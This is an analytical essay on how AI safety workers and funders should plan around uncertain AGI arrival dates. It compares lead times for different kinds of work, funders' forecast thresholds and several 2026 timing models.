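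A fixed window is clearly better for scoring forecasts. Planners can score a forecast of 18% by 2035 once that date arrives, and they can compare it with other forecasts for the same date. A rolling window makes more sense when the twenty years describe how long some kind of work takes to have an effect, because that period starts whenever the work does. Planners need to say which window they mean, particularly when they compare a new estimate with an old one.

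Date-by-date comparisons don't have this problem. In the illustration, if present work is equally useful for both dates, work aimed at arrival in 2030 is worth 1.2 times as much as work aimed at 2040, whether the comparison is made in 2015 or 2026. The ratio stays the same because eleven years without AGI make both dates more likely by the same proportion and don't change the total work that people will have done by each date. Usefulness does change, since people in 2026 can see what 2030 might need much better than people in 2015 could. The answer should change with it, because people really do know more.

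## Which kinds of work depend on how much time is left?

Cotton-Barratt put his line at twenty years because he thought people would need different strategies on either side of it. Whether they do depends partly on how long a piece of work takes to have an effect, and partly on how long it stays useful afterwards. A safety test for a company's newest model might help within weeks and be out of date in two years. A student who takes an interest in AI safety may contribute little for a decade and then a great deal for thirty years.

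### Ord's five considerations

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), described five ways that the timing of work affects its value. Only one of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because it makes early work more likely to be misdirected.

The other four favour an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether people are working on the right things, and redirecting them if they aren't. A movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. Every year it carries on, it trains more of the wrong people.
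- **Self-improvement** covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. Someone who gains a skill at 25 can use it for longer than someone who gains it at 45.
- **Growth** means using work now to get more work later. Invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later on. But it slows once the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
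- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Research with many such stages has to begin well before anyone needs the answer.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit of an early start compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

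He concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research for later. Nearsightedness is a small problem for money, supporters and political influence, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. He allowed some exceptions, since early research can show whether a risk is real and give the subject academic standing, and a movement with only abstract ideas to offer may lose its supporters.

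This order of work depends on Ord's date for AI, which left plenty of time for recruits to train and recruit others. Cotton-Barratt accepted the five considerations but pointed out that the date is uncertain. AI might arrive before the recruits are ready, and an unforeseen event might ruin long preparations. Both possibilities are reasons to do more direct research now than in Ord's schedule.

### How long the work takes

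Some work pays off almost at once. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), says that policy work inside AI companies can matter even if transformative AI arrives very soon. Studies of existing models can also be quick, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed.

Legislation is slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU. Makers of general-purpose models first had obligations under it in August 2025, more than four years later, and the last of the main rules apply from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Part of the second wait comes from a postponement. Rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but lawmakers put them off amid concern that companies and regulators weren't ready, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU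 adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. Counting from the proposal also leaves out any years people spent arguing for a law before then.

simeon_c (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, thought strong measures from the US government would need a major shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years.

Training a researcher takes about as long. Official US statistics in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* show that people who finished in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 8.3 years from their bachelor's degree. The second figure is a reasonable guide to how soon outreach to a final-year undergraduate might produce a trained researcher.

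In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord adds examples from his own experience. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. Ten years before the essay, he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much more of their income, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.

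| Activity | Lead time | Ready if begun at the end of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Short, but no figure given | In time for very early arrival | Delaney |
| Applied safety research | Eleven weeks for one assessment | 2027 | METR |
| Legislation | 4.3 years from proposal to the first duties for makers of general-purpose models, 7.3 years to the last main rules | 2031 to 2034 | Council of the EU, European Commission |
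| A book | About 5 years | 2031 | Forethought |
| A doctorate | 5.7 years | 2032 | NCSES |
| A major shift in US public opinion | Over 7 years | 2034 or later | simeon_c |
| Outreach to final-year students | 8.3 years, if they take a doctorate | 2035 | NCSES |
| Founding a field | About 10 years | 2036 | Forethought |
| A political career | No figure, but better suited to arrival after 2030 | Not given | simeon_c |
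| Building expertise in China | No figure, but better suited to later arrival | Not given | Delaney, simeon_c |
| A mass movement | 17 years to reach 10,000 members | 2043 | Forethought |

Most of these figures fall between four and ten years, and twenty years is not a particular threshold. Even Giving What We Can presumably did good long before its seventeenth year. Cotton-Barratt's remark that careers outreach could take decades to pay off applies best when recruits go on to recruit others. simeon_c suggests that someone who builds a community today might be responsible for many new researchers in twenty years.

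simeon_c drew the line at 2030, which was only seven years away, partly because the date is easy to remember. Before it, the post recommends persuading AI companies to take safety more seriously, along with outreach to senior researchers and to young people motivated enough to contribute within a few years. For arrival after 2030 it favours general community building, work with national governments and building a safety community in China. simeon_c was 90% confident that community building belonged on the later side, but only 65% confident about governments.

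### How long the work stays useful

simeon_c thought a Chinese company or the Chinese government was more likely to be in front if AI takes longer. That reason for working in China has little to do with lead time. It depends on who will build AI, and any work that depends on this can be misdirected if the prediction is wrong. In 2022 simeon_c named OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely builders of AGI before 2030. The post did not mention Anthropic, whose research moved many forecasts in 2026. Someone who had spent the years between getting to know people only at the two named companies would have missed Anthropic.

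Ord expects more changes of this kind by 2035. Different companies may be leading, perhaps because an investment bubble has burst, and high unemployment could make voters far more willing to regulate AI. Planners who take late arrival seriously should therefore be less keen on projects that fit only today's companies and politicians, and more open to ideas that would fail today.

Some work depends much less on the date. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Miles Brundage, whom simeon_c quotes, went further, writing that the right actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". simeon_c disagreed for timelines that differ by more than a couple of years. The table supports simeon_c for anyone deciding whether to start a doctorate, but Brundage could well be right about general skills and money.

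### What a late finish costs

A project with a long lead time still has value, because AI may not arrive before the project is finished. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If we interpolate linearly between the points on his forecast, using a logarithmic time scale, a ten-year project keeps about 56% and a seventeen-year one about 43%. The value falls gradually as the lead time grows.

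On these figures, a ten-year project has to be about 1.8 times as good as an immediate one to break even. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines and the extra value of direct work now, while few people are doing it.

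An earlier forecast implies a much larger loss. If nobody slows AI down, then under the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work, a project that pays off in 2028 has already lost between a third and two thirds of its value.

### Can the slow work wait?

A popular argument for working on early arrival first is that work on later arrival can wait. Delaney calls this option value. People who plan for AGI in 2030 can make new plans if it doesn't arrive that year, but people who plan for 2045 can't go back and change theirs if it arrives in 2030.

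Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and that AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly ten years or exactly twenty. If half of them work on each case during the first decade, the early case will get 2,500 person-years and the later one 7,500, because all 500 will spend the second decade on the later case if AI hasn't arrived by then. The only way to give each case 5,000 is for everyone to work on the early case for the whole first decade.

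Under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model, each case should get work in proportion to its probability, so equal totals are best only if the cases are equally likely. If the chance of early arrival were 30%, the early case should get 3,000 of the 10,000 person-years, which would take 60% of the people during the first decade. If the workforce doubled in the second decade, everyone should start on the early case if its chance was at least one in three.

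This calculation treats a person-year in the second decade as a full substitute for one in the first, which is wrong for work with many stages. Suppose the later case needs a new research field, which takes ten years to found, and then a generation of doctoral students, who take almost six more. If nobody starts until year ten, even 500 people can't finish by year twenty, so somebody has to start by about year four. Delaney concedes the same about community building, which "cannot be speedrun at the end".

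A late start also limits growth. A movement that grows by 10% a year will be 2.6 times smaller when AI arrives if it starts ten years later.

The reply correctly shows that a few slow projects must start now, but it is no reason to move half the workforce to the later case. Twenty founders might be enough to get the new field going, which would leave 480 people for the early case.

It is also hard to know which slow projects should start early. Deep research may need the most stages, but it is also the most likely to address the wrong problem. In *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post with the master's-degree calculation, tlevin (2026) points out that a degree is fairly flexible, while researchers preparing for a distant arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

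AI might do the slow research quickly near the end. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this, although it is about technological progress in general, not safety. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments also include computations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment.

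Trammell doesn't claim that this will stop AI from greatly speeding up research. Automated researchers could share code and results without years of training, and each could get better at judging what to try. Hardly anyone has measured how far research can be split up, so a planner who relies on AI to finish a fifteen-year programme in one year is taking a large risk. The risk looks greater for legislation and political careers, where much of the time goes on persuading people and earning their trust.

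### The last chance may come before arrival

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before AI controls anything. The discussion so far has used a different deadline, the arrival of AI.

In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, many weaker systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development. In the third, AI is strong only at persuasion, and AI tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

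If the point of no return comes before AI arrives, there is less time for slow work. Suppose AI arrives in 2036 but the point of no return comes in 2032. A student who starts a doctorate at the end of 2026 would graduate around 2032, more than three years before AI arrives but just as the chance to use the doctorate disappears.

Different groups probably reach this point at different times. In the example of the profitable AI systems, campaigners for a new law may have lost their chance while engineers inside the companies still have theirs. Kokotajlo defined the point relative to a particular group's influence, which he allowed might fade over several years or might already be fading. Some chances also come after arrival. tlevin expects important decisions in the years before and after it, including how people use AI's abilities if they avoid disaster. A plan to influence how people use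 those abilities has a later deadline than a plan to prevent a takeover.

### Why people with the same forecast need different boundaries

Two people who agree about when transformative AI will arrive may still need to plan for different timelines, because one can act sooner than the other. An engineer at an AI company can influence a safety decision next month. A 17-year-old who earns a doctorate at 30.8, the median age NCSES reports, will finish in about 2040. Ord's forecast gives a slightly better than even chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. Delaney therefore advises people in AI companies and key government jobs to concentrate on very short timelines, and school students to concentrate on longer ones.

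How much it matters to persuade senior researchers rather than junior ones also depends on how much time is left. simeon_c guessed that over the following five years, persuading one senior researcher to care about AI safety would be worth at least ten times as much as persuading a junior one. Over thirty years, the junior researcher could catch up.

How dangerous people think AI is also affects which arrival dates they should plan for. Delaney lists neglectedness, predictability and option value as reasons to act on early arrival, and adds one called "firefighting". If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it does but 2% if it comes later, early arrival accounts for about 70% of the total danger despite being unlikely. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain might instead plan for late arrival. If humanity survives only in a few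 unusual futures, those may be the ones where it had longest to prepare.

Delaney gives other reasons to plan for late arrival: many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, some work has to be done in sequence over many years, and the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of safety rules. Preparing for the very best futures might also take more time, though Delaney notes that a longer wait could make an autocracy more likely to lead AI development.

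Delaney finds the reasons for early arrival a bit stronger and suggests planning around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is around 2032 or 2033 in Ord's forecast. It is about 2044 in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't come this century.

A commenter on simeon_c's post objected that nobody knows enough to plan around a single date. simeon_c replied that working with a full range of dates is too demanding for most individuals and organisations, who should pick a year and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. simeon_c thought large funders should keep the whole range in mind and, despite expecting AGI fairly soon, wanted them to fund work that suits late arrival, such as AI safety in China.

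## What have funders decided on the strength of a twenty-year date?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to spend more senior staff time on AI risk than on its other causes. Staff time mattered more than money that year because few projects were ready for a grant. Karnofsky, who announced the plan, based it partly on his view that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Without that belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority.

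### Why Karnofsky looked twenty years ahead

Karnofsky explained his choice of period in a follow-up post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He thought philanthropy was well suited to long-term investments, since many past grants had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when they helped a new field grow. For such a funder, something that might happen within 20 years is "urgent". Like Cotton-Barratt, he was thinking about how long the work takes. This explains why he looked a couple of decades ahead, but not why he chose 20 years over 15 or 30.

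The chance of early arrival also changed Karnofsky's mind about whether present work could help. He had given significant weight to the objection that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical research would be irrelevant. That objection is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, Karnofsky had raised his estimates of both p(S), the probability that AI arrives soon, and n(S), the usefulness of present work on that scenario.

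Yet much of the work Karnofsky planned to fund would take years to produce results. One of his main goals was to get more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks, and Cotton-Barratt had expected recruitment to help little if AI came within 20 years. Karnofsky's plan still looks reasonable, because a student who started a doctorate in 2016 would typically have finished by 2022, well before the 20-year period ended in 2036.

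His 10% rested mainly on long discussions with three AI researchers who were friends of his: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the core problems that AI research still had to solve, and it wasn't clear that the list was very long. He would have given a lower estimate if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the three researchers had given lower odds. He conceded that they were not a representative sample and that he might be in an echo chamber.

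Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would lose its high priority if the probability were "negligible", but he never said how low that was. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Readers could not tell from his posts whether a fall from 10% to 4% should change the organisation's plans.

### The Future Fund's thresholds

Beckstead and colleagues were far more specific in September 2022. They published three estimates about AI, along with the figures that would significantly change the Future Fund's thinking:

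| Event | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Anyone whose analysis moved an estimate to one of these thresholds would win $500,000. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either the 2043 estimate or the catastrophe estimate below 3% or above 75%. The fund expected that learning it was wrong would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". It reserved the main prizes for large changes because they would have clearer consequences for its work.

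Each lower threshold is about half the estimate, and each upper one is a little over twice the estimate. That makes sense if the value of work on AI risk is proportional to the probability of the danger, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula. But separate thresholds can miss a combination of smaller changes. If the risk of catastrophe is the same whenever AGI arrives, the fund's figures imply a 3% chance of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2043. If new arguments lowered the 20% to 14% and the 15% to 10%, that chance would fall by more than half, to 1.4%, without either estimate reaching its threshold.

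The thresholds also cover only part of what a funder needs to know. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that entrants would see "nobody can do much about the risk" as an out-of-scope argument. If that argument were correct, the fund should have moved its money even if all three probabilities stayed the same.

Another commenter found it odd to offer so much money for changing one person's mind. The estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he warned that his colleagues and the fund's backers did not necessarily share them. As a check, the fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters review some entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, it could still win $200,000.

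Nobody found out whether the thresholds would have changed any funding, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### What if the date had been 2038 or 2048?

Beckstead gave enough detail to estimate his odds of AGI by other dates. He described his forecast as a rough trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year in 2022 as in 2100. For the total to reach 60% by 2100, the annual probability must start at about 1.04% and fall steadily to 0.52%. That implies a 19.6% chance of AGI by the start of 2043, close to the 20% he stated.

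| Start of year | Estimated chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 10% |
| 2038 | 15% |
| 2043 | 20% |
| 2048 | 24% |
| 2075 | 45% |

Moving the date by five years in either direction would not have crossed either threshold. The fund would have had to ask about 2033 to reach the lower one or 2075 to reach the upper one.

If the fund had asked about a different date, it would presumably have chosen different thresholds too, but the date would still have affected which arguments could win. For example, if an entrant had convinced Beckstead that AGI was impossible before 2033 but left his odds for each later year unchanged, his estimate for 2043 would have fallen from 19.6% to 9.3%, low enough to win the $500,000 prize. If the fund had instead asked about 2048 and set the lower threshold at half its estimate, or 12%, the same argument would have lowered the estimate from 24% to 13.7% and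 missed the prize.

A fixed date also leaves less time for AGI to arrive as it gets closer, which can trigger a funding change for the wrong reason. If Beckstead had learned nothing after 2022 except that AGI had not arrived, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 would have dropped to 10% by about the middle of 2033. A fund that followed the rule mechanically would then have made a major change to its grants, even though the chance of AGI within the next ten years would have been slightly higher than it was in 2022.

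Forecasts have moved the other way. Ord's median is 2038, so he puts more than half of his probability before 2043, and the October 2025 Metaculus distribution puts roughly 70% there. Both are well above the Future Fund's upper threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which uses a stricter definition, gives about 27%, between the two thresholds. A fund that still used Beckstead's rule would therefore have to choose which forecast to believe before it could decide whether to change its plans.

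### Open Philanthropy's contest

In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest, which Schukraft and Favaloro called the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. The contest offered $225,000 in total for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or on the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070.

Open Philanthropy (2023) published the range of views on its judging panel but set no thresholds. Panelists' estimates for AGI by 2043 ran from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures that would have changed the Future Fund's thinking. Their estimates for catastrophe ran from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the gap between the Future Fund's thresholds. The panelists worked for the same funder and had access to much the same research, but they disagreed enough to justify very different budgets under the Future Fund's rule.

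The contest also rewarded essays that changed the shape of a panelist's forecast without changing the central estimate. This addresses a weakness of giving a single probability by a date, which doesn't show when AGI is most likely to arrive within that period. Two people might both give AGI a 20% chance by 2043, one because they expect it either before 2030 or not for many decades, and the other because they put the whole 20% between 2036 and 2043. If AGI does arrive by 2043, a law that takes seven years to come into force could help only in the second person's forecast.

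The judges chose six winners from 135 submissions (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Only one of the six was mainly about arrival dates. In that essay, which shared first prize, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years, because interest rates would otherwise be higher. Investors stand to lose a lot of money if they are wrong, so this is some evidence for later arrival. However, a commenter replied that news of transformative AI might make people keener to invest, and the extra money they supplied could push interest rates down.

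The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable in a way that defeats safety measures. The remaining winners were David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates, who all wrote about the size or nature of the risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose estimate for 2043 was under 1%, did not win a prize. The Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million for an argument that persuaded Beckstead of so low a figure.

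In the comments, Schukraft wrote that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He also warned against treating Open Philanthropy as having a single view. The winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, which is unsurprising because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own opinions. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

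It is hard to tell whether the judges kept their views because the views were sound or because the judges were hard to persuade. Either way, the contest gives no example of a funder changing a grant because a probability changed.

### Changing plans without a threshold

The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a bigger change on the basis of a much closer date. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It thought that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people had limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became settled.

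The date made 80,000 Hours willing to give up more of its other work for AI, which had already been at the top of its list of problems since 2016. The charity planned to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the wider effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online, and its job board continued to list other kinds of work, though with a higher bar.

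The charity called this a bet that might not pay off, and acknowledged that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected. It gave no probability for AGI by 2030, and "plausible" could mean 10% or 50%. It also gave no figure that would make it reverse course, though it planned to identify warning signs later. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the charity's beliefs still support its plan, as they could have with the Future Fund. By the end of November 2026 it was working to an even shorter horizon, with a post by Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours (2026) urging readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety.

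Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also sped up. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It approved $10 million for a new institute, meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it.

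The head of this grantmaking gave shorter timelines as one reason for the increase, without stating a probability or a threshold. Another was that many new donors might soon enter the field, and funding organisations now can give them time to hire and expand so that they use later donations well. That second reason would hold even if nobody had changed their forecast, so the sixfold rise in two years doesn't measure the effect of the forecasts alone.

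Shorter timelines have affected what kinds of grants funders make, as well as how much they give. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that staff had shifted towards identifying gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organisations. Many important gaps had attracted no good applications, and waiting for some is riskier when there is less time. But finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, so the team had to close one of its open calls for proposals.

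Coefficient Giving has one team that works out what to do if transformative AI comes within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Its head of grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes much longer. If that's right and AI arrives later than forecast, Coefficient Giving will have spent some of its money too quickly, but most of it will still have gone to worthwhile work.

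## What do analyses from 2026 use in place of the twenty-year boundary?

The main analyses of timing from 2026 don't draw a line at twenty years. Forethought compares three single dates, a post on Coefficient Giving's blog uses four-year periods, and Toby Ord wants planners to consider every plausible date. Older models of how fast to spend money already used a curve instead of windows. Coefficient Giving can also divide its AI teams by time horizon without a twenty-year boundary.

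### Three dates and two ways to help

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note Forethought published in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare how much good the same effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is.

In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. In the 2035 case, the leader is probably still American, but it could be a different company or a government project. Taylor and MacAskill think that by 2045 China is about as likely to lead as the US.

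They also expect AI to improve more slowly if automation comes late than if it comes early. AI can help improve software, design chips and produce more chips. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early acceleration would come mainly from software. Also, if each improvement is hard to find, automation comes later and progress after it is slower.

Taylor and MacAskill consider both how far people could reduce the risk of an AI takeover and how valuable the future would be without one. People who argue about dates often consider only the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% and that the future would then be worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 for a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, to the expected value. Raising the value of the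 future by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. Work against takeover is therefore worth more when the future would be good, and work on the quality of the future is worth more when people are likely to keep control of it.

### What the future is worth at each date

Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities to estimate the value of a future without a takeover. Each probability is conditional on the outcomes in the rows above it having gone well.

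| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
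| **Stated value of the future** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Good enough" values are ones that would lead people to something close to the best future if they thought carefully. The last probability covers what could still go wrong once people have such values. For example, they might lock in their values too early, or groups that want different things might fail to reach an agreement that suits them all.

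In her first row, for 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of gaining enough power to dominate everyone else, and China 10%. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the US dominates, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China does. Weighted by each country's chance of dominating, these risks add up to about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10%, because governments have had more time to prepare and AI improves more slowly, but China's chance of dominating rises to 30%.

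Taylor's estimates of how good the future will be are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mostly because MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies, who want the greatest good for everyone, have good enough values. This disagreement largely cancels out when they compare dates, just as the difficulty of valuing existential risk cancelled out of Cotton-Barratt's ratio.

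By Taylor's estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case (0.27/0.21). By MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 points in the 2027 case by Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 by MacAskill's. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, these thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

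Taylor's 2045 figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 should be about 75%, not the 93% she states. Her ranking of the three dates stays the same.

### Different advice for different people

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well meet these thresholds, because they can start immediately, while few others are working on the problem. These researchers and policymakers should concentrate on early arrival.

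Funders have less reason to plan for early dates. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035 there would be more places to spend the money, possibly including AI workers. Once AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as it wants without recruiting anyone. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth in spending doesn't necessarily conflict with that advice, because an organisation it helps to found in 2026 could still be useful in 2035. Timing also affects where funders should keep their savings, because shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful if transformative AI comes early, before those companies can crash or fall behind.

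Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future, for instance by preventing AI-assisted coups, plan for AI to arrive around 2045, which is the opposite of their advice to direct workers. They think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late, so improvements to the future are more likely to count. They are unsure whether such improvements will be easier to make by then. The field should understand the problems better and have more money, but it will probably have less influence over whoever is building AI. Today, many people who work on AI safety have jobs at the leading companies or collaborate with them. They would have much less access to a government project, and less still to one in China.

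The lower takeover risk isn't certain either. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make it fairly easy to train them to act on human values. A later kind of AI, such as one that learned from scratch to win strategy games, could be far harder to make safe.

### How firm is the ranking?

Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or a second attempt on another day, could easily put 2027 first. Before the exercise, they thought the future would probably be worth more if AI came later, because the early cases seemed so chaotic, but afterwards they were much less sure. They consider the idea of counting the future's value more important than their numbers.

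Their table supports the warning. Taylor calls several of her probabilities "illegible guesses", including those for good values and good reflection. Raising just these two from their 2027 levels to their 2035 levels would increase the value of the 2027 case from 0.21 to 0.26, almost the same as the value of the 2035 case.

The estimates also depend on the US becoming much more likely to lose its lead, which Taylor and MacAskill support with only a few brief arguments. Chinese companies may overtake American ones, China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and a late acceleration would depend more on building chip factories, which China may do faster. Ord adds in his Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, that American export controls may have given China a motive to build its own chip industry and, by 2035, thirteen years to do it. These are good reasons to think the US could lose its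 lead, but they don't establish that China will have an even chance of leading by 2045.

The assumption that China's chance of dominating will rise may account for all of 2035's advantage over 2045, but not for its advantage over 2027. If that chance stayed at 10% for all three dates, and the US gained whatever China lost, Taylor's method would give 0.30 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045. But the prospect of Chinese dominance also lowers her estimate of good values in the 2045 case, and probably her estimate of good reflection. If those estimates also stayed at their 2035 levels, 2045 would be worth 0.30 as well. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 would grow from 29% to about 43% if China's chance stayed at 10%.

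Three dates also leave gaps, so a planner who expects full automation in 2031 has to guess whether the world will look more like the 2027 case or the 2035 case. But the method doesn't require the advice to change abruptly between the two, so the planner can choose something in between.

### When will people make the important decisions?

In June 2026, Trevor Levin (posting as tlevin) proposed that planners estimate "when the most important decisions will get made" instead of when AI will reach particular capabilities. These decisions will be spread over years, and some are probably already in the past. The planner weights each period by the importance of its decisions, then adjusts that weight for leverage. Levin called the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

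In tlevin's example, a master's degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone's work 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. For a planner with a single deadline, the end of 2033, studying first and starting work at once are equally good. Starting at once gives seven years, and studying first gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, equivalent to seven years of work without the degree.

Importance weights of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036 break the tie in the degree's favour, by 63 to 60. The remaining 40% falls after 2036, when the degree no longer makes a difference. Levin then triples the first period's weight for leverage and divides the last period's by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the four weights are about 44, 24, 19 and 13. Going straight into a job now scores 44 + 24 + 19, or 87, and the degree scores 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60.

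The break-even multiplier of 1.2 for the first period is probably a little too low, because the 15% covers everything before 2029, including the second half of 2026, when this person would be neither studying nor working in policy. If importance is spread evenly from the date of the post, only about 12 of the 15 percentage points fall in 2027 and 2028, and the break-even multiplier rises to 1.5. That is still only half the multiplier Levin used.

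### The cliff at the start of 2029

Levin's periods roughly match American presidential terms, which often shape policy careers. They also make leverage drop from 3 to 1 just as the student graduates, so the student is studying during all the high-leverage years and benefits from the degree only in low-leverage ones.

The next table shows what happens if that drop comes at other dates. It spreads each period's importance evenly over its years, with all 15 points of the first period in 2027 and 2028, and leaves out the final rescaling, which doesn't affect the comparison.

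| Leverage falls from 3 to 1 at the start of | Job | Degree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 75 | 63 | Job, by 19% |
| 2029 | 90 | 63 | Job, by 43% |
| 2031 | 115 | 98 | Job, by 17% |
| 2033 | 140 | 133 | Job, by 5% |
| 2035 | 160 | 161 | Degree, by under 1% |

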